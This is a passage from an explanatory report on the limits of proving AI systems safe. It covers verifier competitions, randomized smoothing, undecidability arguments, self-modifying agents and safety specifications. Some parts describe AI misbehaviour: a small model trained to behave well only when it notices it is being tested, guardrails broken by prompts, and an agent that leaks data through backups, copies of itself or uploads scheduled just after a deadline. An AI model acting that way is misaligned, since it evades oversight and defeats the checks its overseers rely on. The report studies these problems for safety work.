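They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that was fast for every network would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. To see why the problem is this hard, we can turn a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to find true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Each input of the network represents one variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. For an input x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero exactly when x is 0 or 1. For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(c − a − b) is zero exactly when the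 example clause is satisfied. An input that makes all these quantities zero therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Reluplex's main test was a set of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice. One property says that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". This is a stronger statement than local robustness because it covers a range of situations that matter to a pilot. Some of these proofs took Reluplex seconds, some took days, and some never finished.

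The same 186 problems are now part of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers that began in 2020. In 2026, three verifiers solved all of them with a limit of 116 seconds per problem (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). They proved the property in 139 cases, and in the other 47 they found a counterexample, which revealed a violation that nobody could have found by reading the network's weights.

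*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that the networks and specifications became larger and more complex every year from 2020 to 2022. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. The 2026 edition ranked 13 tools. α,β-CROWN came first on both tracks and solved 94% of the problems on the main track (3,164 of 3,373).

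| Task | Type of network | Parameters | Problems | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Fully connected | 13,000 | 186 | 139 proved, 47 counterexamples |
| Labelling photos (VGG-16) | Convolutional | 138 million | 18 | 18 proved |
| Labelling photos (TinyImageNet) | Residual | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 proved, 39 counterexamples |
| Labelling photos (CIFAR-10) | Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 proved |
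| Recognising traffic signs | Binarised | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 36 counterexamples, none proved |
| Classifying sentences | Fully connected | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 proved, 662 counterexamples |

Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner had no trouble with the largest network, but some of that network's 18 properties allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify, even though their designers kept them shallow and allowed each pixel value to change by only 1/255. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer benchmark, had removed the easiest problems, so 123 out of 200 is not a success rate for typical photos. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 as proved. But hardly any problems in this benchmark have known counterexamples, so false reports may go undetected, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

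Some of the properties are also very narrow. One benchmark tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object when its camera moves, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

### How far to trust a verifier

In the competition, "proved" means that a tool reported a proof. Tools do not have to supply a proof certificate, although the organisers want to require one eventually. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a counterexample has to produce it. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN, counting missing counterexamples as incorrect.

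Vibecheck, which came second, had none. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The result is impressive, but it comes from testing. Without a certificate to check, a user has to trust the whole program.

Another gap comes from rounding, because many verifiers model a network's arithmetic as exact, while the chips that run the network round their results. Ladner and colleagues note that whether a point very close to the boundary counts as a counterexample can depend on the details of the arithmetic. A property proved with a very thin margin could therefore fail on the actual machine.

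Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One network in the competition labels 85% of CIFAR-10 test photos correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it labels 60% correctly even after changes of up to 2/255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures are 58% and 35%. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues) cites this loss of accuracy as a reason why few practical applications use such training.

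### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works without examining the network's internals. The system adds random noise to many copies of a photo, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the photo barely changes the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot much change the share of copies that receive each label.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter made this precise in 2019. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. The winning label then stays the same for every photo within a distance of

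R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, measured in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. R is the straight-line distance between two photos, each treated as a list of numbers.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the system estimates it by sampling. Suppose σ is 0.5 and all 1,000 noisy copies get the label "cat". By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.997. Φ⁻¹(0.997) is about 2.75, so R is about 1.37. For a small colour photo with 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, an R of this size covers changing every value by up to about 6/255.

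The formula is a theorem, but p comes from a sample, so there is up to a 5% chance that the sample was misleading and the stated radius is too large. More samples reduce that risk or increase the radius, but slowly. With 100,000 copies, all labelled "cat", R rises only to about 2.0.

The method works for networks of any size because it only has to run them. But every answer takes many runs, and the noise can make the answers worse. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so a developer who deploys the original network without the noise gets no guarantee.

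### Proofs from understanding

Local robustness concerns one input at a time. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove how well a network performs over all its inputs. They used mechanistic interpretability, working out from the network's weights what algorithm it had learned.

Researchers trained 151 very small, single-layer transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models got 99.92% of answers right. The researchers found that the models put more attention on larger numbers and then copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of one in a number multiplies the attention on it by about 3.4.

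There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so a computer can prove a model's accuracy by trying them all. An explanation of the model allows shorter proofs. For example, the order of the numbers hardly matters to these models, so a proof can assume the worst order and skip the rest. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, which included these:

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
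|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Consider at most three different numbers at a time | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third is 16 times shorter than the second, but it guarantees only 70% accuracy for models that are almost always right. More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for testing explanations.

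The main obstacle was what the researchers call compounding structureless errors. Even in these models, some parts look like noise that nobody can explain. Suppose 10,000 unexplained terms each change a score by 0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. But a proof cannot assume this, so it has to allow for a total of 100. In a model with many layers, these worst-case errors can quickly compound and make a bound worthless.

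This is a serious problem for larger models, because even short inputs are too numerous to test exhaustively. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible eight-token prompts.

### Attempts on larger transformers

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a zonotope method to try to show that GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, keeps the same top choice for the next token when the numbers representing the prompt change slightly. Part of the calculation relies on an error term that the researchers measured on samples and then doubled to eliminate the false guarantees they had seen near the boundary. The result is useful evidence but not a proof, because an error measured on samples, even when doubled, is not a proven upper limit. The paper also tests BERT-tiny, a model with 4.4 million parameters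 that classifies text as positive or negative, on inputs of eight tokens.

Llama 4 Maverick, the model used to test FlashProve, is about 3,200 times larger than GPT-2. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb, 2026) reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025. It found that scaling to large models was a persistent problem, and it left language models for future research. Faster chips and better bounds will probably narrow this gap, as they did for the collision-avoidance networks.

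### No formula for a harmless answer

Besides scale, another difficulty is defining the property to prove. Every proof described so far had a precise one. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs with a physical meaning and five possible pieces of advice, so an engineer can write "do not advise 'clear of conflict'" as an inequality. In the experiment by Gross and colleagues, arithmetic determines which number is largest. For a language model, the unsafe set S would have to contain every harmful reply to every prompt, and nobody has formally defined that set.

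One substitute that Dolcetti and colleagues mention is requiring similar outputs for similar inputs. But questions with similar wording can need very different answers. A model should not give the same reply to "Can I mix bleach with water?" and "Can I mix bleach with ammonia?" A model that consistently gives dangerous advice would also meet this requirement.

Proofs about the sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP come closer to establishing a safety property. One classifier is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, so that a chatbot can answer honestly. The benchmark's designers took a question, generated rephrasings, and used a separate language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing those lists. A new rephrasing may fall outside the box,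 and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers or the chatbot's reply.

Another option is to let a second network define the property. VNN-COMP has a benchmark in which a network generates pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance. No formula defines what a vehicle 20 metres away looks like, so a second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the request. A proof shows that the two networks agree, but both could be wrong.

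For a language model, the second network would be a classifier that detects harmful text. The proof would not rule out harmful text that the classifier misses, and a developer who kept training the model until the proof succeeded might only teach it to produce such text. Some properties of text are easy to state exactly, such as "the reply never contains this password", but a simple filter can enforce those without any proof about the weights.

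## Do undecidability and incompleteness theorems rule out provable safety?

Several papers argue that an AI system could not be proved safe even if someone wrote down exactly what it must never do. They base this on theorems about logic and computation that Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and Henry Rice published between 1931 and 1953. The theorems are correct, but their consequences for real systems depend on what "safe" means in each paper and which systems the paper covers.

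### Why no checker can be perfect

In 1936, Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a program G that takes the text of any program p and uses H to determine whether p stops when given its own text. If p stops, G runs forever, and if p runs forever, G stops. When we give G its own text, it stops exactly if it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

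Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. For example, a computer can easily check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines.

To see why this applies to safety, call a program "unsafe" if it eventually drives the cleaning robot onto the stairs, and suppose we have a perfect safety checker.

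1. Take any program Q and input w, and ask whether Q stops on w.
2. Write a new program that runs Q on w without moving the robot, and then drives the robot onto the stairs.
3. The new program is unsafe if Q stops, and safe if Q runs forever.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore answers the question about Q. No program can do that for every Q and w, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

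The theorem rules out a single procedure that correctly decides whether each program is safe, but it still allows a proof that a particular program is safe, and the seL4 kernel has such a proof. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

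The theorem also allows a verifier that rejects whatever it cannot prove safe within, say, an hour. That verifier always gives an answer and is sound but incomplete.

### Systems that can run any program

CSER was replying to Alfonseca and colleagues, who argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligent system will not harm people. Their proof is essentially the one above, with a harmful action in place of the stairs. They knew the proof doesn't apply to every particular program, so they added the assumption that a superintelligence could run arbitrary programs as parts of itself, in ways nobody can foresee. Predicting what it will do would then require predicting what every program will do.

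CSER answered that engineers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary either. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but we don't conclude that people are unpredictable in principle.

The assumption looks more realistic now than it did in 2021, because AI agents routinely write programs and run them. But we can often prove something about a computer without predicting what its programs will do. seL4 keeps programs out of each other's memory whatever they compute, and a robot whose motors have no "down" command will not drive down the stairs, whatever its software does. The argument is stronger when the harm lies in the result of a computation, such as a recipe for a poison, because restrictions on memory or motors don't prevent the program from producing it. Developers then have to prove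 something about the particular program or refuse to run it.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies how well such refusals can work. An AI assistant submits programs, and a gatekeeper reads the code and decides which may run. A program is safe if it never performs a forbidden operation. To approve or reject a program, the gatekeeper needs a certificate that a machine can check in finite time, but there is no limit on the certificate's length or on the time spent searching for it.

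Given unlimited time, the gatekeeper can identify every unsafe program, because the certificate is the number of steps after which the forbidden operation occurs. But even then, no system of certificates covers every safe program without also covering some unsafe ones. Two other rules are harder to certify. One requires a program's public output to be the same whichever of two secrets it holds, and the other requires every request to get an answer eventually. For either rule, no system of certificates covers exactly the programs that comply, and none covers exactly those that break the rule.

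One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward in order and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸. The program is short and easy to read, but proving it safe would mean proving the conjecture. A gatekeeper can reject the program with little loss.

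Every sound checker also has a safe program that it can never approve. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the checker would approve an unsafe program. A sound checker therefore accepts none, so the search never ends and the program never performs the operation. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, each less than 1,000 characters longer than its checker. An attacker gains little from this construction, since it only produces a harmless program that the checker doesn't approve.

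### Incompleteness

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. Some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in such a system. This can seem to contradict Gödel's completeness theorem, which Tegmark and Omohundro use to argue that a safety property with no proof must have a violation.

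The two theorems are compatible because they use different standards of truth. The completeness theorem covers statements that are true in every structure that fits the axioms. The axioms of arithmetic fit the ordinary whole numbers, but they also fit stranger structures with extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but our axioms cannot prove it. Then in one of these stranger structures, the Goldbach program performs the forbidden operation, but only after a number of steps larger than any ordinary number, which no real computer could reach. So for programs with unlimited memory, the lack of a proof does not necessarily mean that the program could actually cause harm.

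Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concludes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a verifier that relies on one formal system will either fail to certify some safe systems or certify some unsafe ones. This is correct, and engineers who use verifiers already accept that these tools fail to certify some safe programs.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, conclude that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once, but they define these terms in unusual ways. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

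Let A be an AI system that judges whether programs always stop. The proof uses a program that runs A on the program's own text, then loops forever if A answers "always stops" and stops at once otherwise. In the simplest case, A always gives some answer. Because A is safe, it cannot falsely answer "always stops", so the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning, but A can never output this conclusion, so A is not an AGI.

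The argument depends on the word "every" in the definition of AGI, because one contrived problem is enough to disqualify A. A different safe system could answer that problem correctly and would fail only on a program written about itself. People have similar blind spots, and few of us would conclude from them that a person lacks general intelligence. For example, Alice cannot truthfully assert the sentence "Alice will never assert this sentence." Asserting it would make it false, but if she never does, it is true and anyone else can say so.

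Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people can outthink machines in general, and they accept that real deployments may use more practical definitions. Their definition of "safe" is much closer to "sound" than to "harmless", since a system that gave accurate instructions for making nerve gas would meet it.

### Guardrails and tests

In 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced that its scientist Apostol Vassilev had proved there will always be a way to prompt an AI system to disregard its rules. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* repeated the claim, which covers every finite set of guardrails. In this claim, a system is safe if its guardrails block every prompt that its owner's policy forbids.

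The proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Some strings of text are so irregular that only a long program can print them. Suppose a checker could prove, for some string, that every program that prints it is longer than a million bits. We could then write a program that searches for the first string with such a proof and prints it. Storing the number one million takes only 20 bits, and the rest of the program, including the checker, might take a few thousand. The program would be far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the proof about the string it prints, so the checker can never find such a proof.

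Vassilev applies the argument to forbidden prompts. There are infinitely many of them, because an attacker can always lengthen one by adding a harmless sentence about the weather. So for any n, infinitely many forbidden prompts can only be generated by a program of more than n bits, but for large enough n the checker cannot prove this of any particular prompt.

But a guardrail can block a prompt without computing the length of the shortest program that prints it. A filter that rejects every prompt except "What time is it?" blocks all of the infinitely many forbidden prompts, and the theorem still holds. The theorem therefore does not show that every set of guardrails lets some forbidden prompt through. Vassilev's second version, for systems that accept prompts only up to a certain length, has the same gap.

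The conclusion may still be right for chatbots people would want to use. Vassilev points out that "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a question about history, an academic question or a request for help with a crime. Attackers have also repeatedly found new ways around guardrails. He advises continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails and planning for quick recovery. The history of successful attacks supports this advice independently of the theorem.

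Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes a narrower claim about tests. A system that always follows its rules and one that follows them only when it notices signs of a test may produce the same results in every test. If they do, we cannot tell from the tests which one we have. Santos-Grueiro calls a hypothesis about a system's alignment verifiable only if no other hypothesis would lead to the same observations. Under the paper's assumptions, a finite set of tests cannot verify alignment in this sense when a system can react to signs of testing, so a good result shows only that the system behaves well under test conditions.

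As an example, he trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, to comply when a prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation. It complied perfectly with those prompts but behaved differently when prompts indicated an evaluation less directly.

This result covers only evidence from a system's inputs and outputs. Santos-Grueiro writes that making alignment verifiable again would take other information, such as what happens inside the model. A proof about the weights would provide such information, so the result is an argument for proofs, if anyone can produce them.

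### Undecidable or merely too expensive?

The halting problem is undecidable only for programs with no limit on memory or time. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ possible states. If it runs without outside input for more than 2ᵐ steps, it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on, so watching it for that long reveals everything it will ever do. Questions about finite machines are therefore decidable in principle, though answering them often takes an absurd amount of computation. The NP-completeness of neural network verification is also a result about how much computation is needed.

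In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose building only AI systems that are certain to halt, such as neural networks of fixed size. If such a network's input has L bits, a computer can try all 2ᴸ inputs and use a "judge function" to decide whether each output is acceptable. For a small colour photo of 3,072 eight-bit values, that means 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ inputs.

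Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge on each output as it appears and replacing any it rejects with a fixed output that it accepts. This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, without any proof about the network. They acknowledge that the hard part is then writing a judge that captures what people want.

An agent may also run forever if it keeps calling a network until it decides that its task is complete. Melo and colleagues propose forcing such an agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps, and limiting the final states to about 32 so that experts could examine each one. They note that halting makes alignment decidable but does not guarantee it. A safety proof does not always require halting, since the robot's column controller runs forever and a list of two cells is enough to prove it safe.

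A time limit makes safety decidable too, because a gatekeeper can run the program in a sandbox for the permitted T steps and see what happens. Pérez-Acle shows that if programs can simulate one another efficiently, any checker that is always right must spend roughly T steps on some programs, even if it reads the code instead of running it. The hard case is a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to do this within T steps, the prediction is wrong. A faster checker must therefore make mistakes or give no answer on some programs.

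Gumbau Mezquita objects that Melo and colleagues have only moved the problem. The behavior of one finite machine is decidable, but an AI system that rewrites itself might end up on any of infinitely many finite machines. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem shows that no algorithm can decide which logical statements hold in all finite structures. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a procedure that works for every statement, but individual statements can still be proved. For example, Turing's 1949 proof about the factorial routine covers every whole number n.

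### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's main result concerns self-modification. Suppose a fixed procedure modifies any program it is given, and makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the modification will change its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "this program is as safe after the modification as before".

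A system whose behaviour keeps changing can have a lasting safety certificate, contrary to his conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can. Suppose a system is safe if it always answers and never answers 10, and each modification adds 2 to all of a system's answers. The theorem's conditions hold, since a system that always answers 8 is safe now but unsafe after one modification. But a system that starts by answering every question with 1 will then answer 3, then 5, then 7. Its behaviour never stops changing, and it is provably safe forever because its answers are always odd.

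The example is trivial, but developers could likewise allow only modifications that preserve some invariant. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting modifications avoids his theorem, but says it sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. That loss could be large for a system that improves by retraining itself, since nobody knows an invariant that retraining would reliably preserve.

He also argues that one AI system cannot usefully certify another. A supervisor that could understand all the behaviour of a general AI system would have to be a general AI system itself, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on. This is a fair warning about plans that rely on one AI system's own judgment of another. Proof certificates avoid the regress, because a short program can check a proof that only a very capable system could find.

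Another of his theorems states that a safe-looking system can evade any practical verifier forever. But the theorem defines a practical verifier as one that observes the system's behaviour on finitely many inputs, which is testing. A verifier that reads the code can cover infinitely many inputs in one argument.

### Proving a successor safe

Developers might require an AI system that designs its own replacement to first prove that the replacement is safe. If the replacement is a simple controller, this is ordinary verification. The proof is harder if the replacement will reason and make plans, because nobody can list its decisions in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their "tiling" agents approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so the design repeats like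 tiles on a floor.

Suppose agent A takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe. A could build agent B, which would follow the same rule with the same theory. A can prove that B will act only when T proves the action safe. To conclude that B's actions will be safe, A must also prove, within T, that whatever T proves about safety is true.

A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 limits what a formal system T can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. For any statement φ, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if T also proves φ. If T could prove this for every statement of the form "this action is safe", it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including dangerous ones.

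Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true". If we add "φ is false" to T as an axiom, the enlarged theory can prove that T does not prove φ. This is equivalent to proving that the enlarged theory is consistent. A theory that proves its own consistency must be inconsistent, so "φ is false" contradicts T, and T therefore proves φ.

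A could give B a weaker theory, because a stronger theory can prove a weaker one reliable. But B would then have to give its own successor a still weaker theory, and after enough generations the theory might be too weak to reason with. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to continue the sequence indefinitely, but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. They left open how a self-modifying agent that has to reason with probabilities should make decisions.

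This obstacle matters less if people stay responsible for the proof system. Users of Lean already take its logic on trust, since Lean cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Developers could likewise put T in the trusted base and let every generation act only on certificates that the same outside checker accepts. A would then have to prove only that B cannot bypass or alter the checker, not that T is reliable. But this arrangement would not suit a system meant to choose better axioms for itself, and it depends on keeping the checker out of reach of increasingly capable systems.

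### The safe systems that get rejected

In practice, these theorems mean that any sound verifier for general programs will reject some safe ones. Programmers already work with this limitation. Linux, for example, lets users load small programs into its kernel through a system called eBPF, whose verifier rejects any program it cannot prove safe. Programmers can often rewrite a rejected program in a simpler form that passes.

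Pérez-Acle's experiments suggest that hard cases are rare unless someone constructs them. He examined all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple programming language. Sound methods certified 98.2% of them for the rule against forbidden operations and never made a mistake. For the rule about secrets, they certified 42.6% of the programs whose correct answer he could establish. He also generated 2.2 million longer programs at random. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed every violation he knew of. However, random programs are a poor guide to what an AI system would write, especially one trying to get past the checker.

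Crude rules can reject far more safe machines than the theorems require. Pérez-Acle tried approving only machines that contain no forbidden operation, even in a part they never reach. The rule approved 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. All of these machines could be classified exactly, so undecidability did not cause the rejections.

A gatekeeper only has to approve enough safe programs to do the work people need, not every safe program. This is realistic for ordinary software, because programmers can rewrite a program in a form that makes a proof easy. It is harder for trained neural networks, because nobody knows how to rewrite a large one this way.

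## What would a safety specification have to define?

Most safety requirements for AI systems start as a sentence in ordinary language. For an AI agent that works on a company's documents, the requirement might be "the agent sends no data outside this network" (the "network rule"). For a wheeled robot that carries parcels along pavements, it might be "the delivery robot injures no one" (the "robot rule"). Both sentences are clear to a person, but a verifier cannot use either as it stands.

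*Agents as Software* (2026) divides the specification of an AI agent into an abstract model of the agent, a logic for making statements about the model, and a set of basic predicates, such as "this message left the network", from which engineers build the statements. Several good logics already exist, so most of the work is in defining the model and the predicates.

### Three forms of a safety claim

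The simplest safety claim forbids something forever. In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen, it looks like this:

□ ¬bad

The box means "at every moment from now on" and ¬ means "not". The rule that the cleaning robot is never in cell 4 had this form. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) calls the set of permitted states a safety envelope, and a proof has to show that the agent stays inside the envelope whatever policy it follows.

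A probability bound tolerates a small risk:

P_m(bad within T) ≤ ε, for every model m in M

Here P_m is the probability under model m, T is a length of time, ε is the largest risk people will accept, and M is a set of models covering whatever the engineers are unsure about. The bound has to hold even for the worst model in the set. The building manager's requirement for the wet floor was a bound of this kind, with T equal to 100 moves.

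A relative bound compares the system with a world in which it does nothing. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI, and its director, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, gives as an example an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". One way to write this is:

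P_m(harm within T if the system runs) − P_m(harm within T if it does nothing) ≤ ε, for every model m in M

None of these formulas means anything until someone has defined each of its terms, as well as what counts as the system.

### The boundary of the system

If "the agent" in the network rule means only a running program, the agent can save a document in a shared folder that a backup program later uploads, and it won't have broken the rule because it sent nothing itself. It could also start a copy of itself on another machine, or write a script for a colleague to run. A rule that covered only the weights would be even weaker, because weights never send anything. *Agents as Software* suggests explicitly modelling tools, memory, sub-agents and the environment's responses, which brings some of these routes within what the specification covers.

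For the network rule, engineers can more easily move the boundary outwards and require that no data from any machine the agent can reach ever crosses the edge of the network. Nobody then has to work out which program, copy or successor caused a transmission, but every other program on those machines loses its outside connection too. An employee could still read the agent's report and repeat it over the phone, so the specification has to state whether that counts as a transmission.

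The delivery robot's boundary could include the parcel (which may fall on someone), the remote operator who takes over at difficult crossings, and next month's software update. If the boundary excludes the operator, the safety claim doesn't cover injuries that happen under remote control. The number of robots also matters, because a limit of one injury per 10,000 years for each robot allows a fleet of 10,000 to cause an average of one injury a year.

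### State variables and sensors

A specification has to define "bad" in terms of variables in the model. For the network rule, these are packets, ports and addresses, which computers store exactly, so a network switch can read them directly. The robot rule concerns people's bodies and the forces on them, but the robot has only camera images and distance readings.

Engineers might therefore prove only that the robot never hits anything its software has labelled as a person. This is much easier than proving that it never hits a person, but a robot with a broken camera would pass even if it hit people. *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for checking household robots against rules in temporal logic, avoids the problem by working in simulation, where the simulator supplies correct labels that aren't available in real homes. The framework also checks only a sample of runs, so it can find violations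 but can't formally guarantee that there are none.

Sensor readings can also arrive late. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, adapted "shields", components that block unsafe actions, to cope with delayed observations, and tested them in a driving simulator. If the delivery robot moves at 1.5 metres per second towards someone walking towards it at 2 metres per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds means they are 0.7 metres closer than the latest reading shows. The specification needs a maximum delay and a maximum error for each sensor, or the proof will apply only to a robot whose sensors have neither.

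The network rule has a similar problem if the company wants to allow some messages. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) includes a rule that keeps private data out of an agent's emails. Something has to label data as private while the agent is working, and anything derived from private data needs a label at least as strict. One wrong label can let private data out without breaking the formal rule. A ban on all outgoing data is easy to state largely because it needs no labels.

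### Forbidden outcomes

"No data" could mean no packets or no information. Suppose the agent may send only the word "running", once a day. It could still leak a secret through the minute at which it sends the message. To rule this out, the specification has to require that any two runs that differ only in the secret look the same from outside. No single run can reveal a violation, so □ ¬bad cannot express this rule. Computer scientists call such a property a hyperproperty, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow hyperproperties in safety specifications.

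For the robot, "no collisions" looks like a natural substitute for "injures no one". But no robot can guarantee it, because a cyclist can ride into a robot that is standing still. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used a theorem prover to establish four more modest properties for a broad class of robot controllers:

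| Property | What the robot guarantees | What the proof needs to know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never hits a stationary obstacle | Obstacles do not move |
| Passive safety | It is never in a collision while it is moving | The obstacles' maximum speed |
| Passive friendly safety | It also leaves moving obstacles enough room to avoid it | Their minimum braking power and maximum reaction time as well |
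| Passive orientation safety | It avoids collisions only in the directions it is responsible for, such as ahead and to the sides | Obstacles are responsible for collisions from behind |

A passively safe robot may stop right in front of a cyclist who has no time to brake. Passive friendly safety rules this out. But all four properties concern collisions, and a robot can injure people without one, for instance by dropping a parcel that someone trips over. (Defining harm itself is a harder problem.)

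Dalrymple and colleagues add that a system must be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it is under no pressure to keep doing more. A robot can fully satisfy "injures no one", but if the specification is "makes the streets as safe as possible", it could always do a little better, perhaps by blocking the traffic.

### The baseline for comparison

Some harm will happen whatever the system does. Suppose that even without the robot, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each day that somebody gets hurt on the streets where it works. Every robot, even one locked in its depot, would fail a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the daily chance of any injury there. The relative bound solves this by subtracting the risk that exists anyway.

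The answer then depends on what "doing nothing" means. For a robot halfway across a road, it could mean stopping there, which is dangerous. If it means the robot stays in the depot, a van may deliver the parcels instead. Suppose the van would add 3 in 10,000 to the daily risk and the robot 1 in 10,000. The robot makes the streets safer than the van would, but less safe than if nobody delivered anything.

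Subtraction also permits trade-offs, because a robot that prevents one injury for each one it causes has a difference of zero. To forbid this, the specification would have to limit the probability of an injury that would not have happened without the robot. That requires comparing the same day with and without the robot, and since people can observe only one of these, they have to model the other.

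The network rule doesn't need a baseline, because the permitted number of packets is zero whatever would have happened otherwise.

### The time horizon

A proof of □ ¬bad covers all future time, as the list of two cells did for the cleaning robot, but a probability bound usually needs a time limit T. If the delivery robot has at least a one in a billion chance of injuring someone on each trip, whatever happened on earlier trips, it will almost certainly injure someone eventually, so no ε below 1 would be achievable without T.

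If a specification counts only harm that occurs before a time limit T, it will miss harm that occurs soon after. An agent could schedule an upload for one minute after T. A robot could leave a parcel on dark steps on its last trip before T, and someone could fall over it the next morning. The specification therefore needs one period in which the system may act and a longer one in which its effects count.

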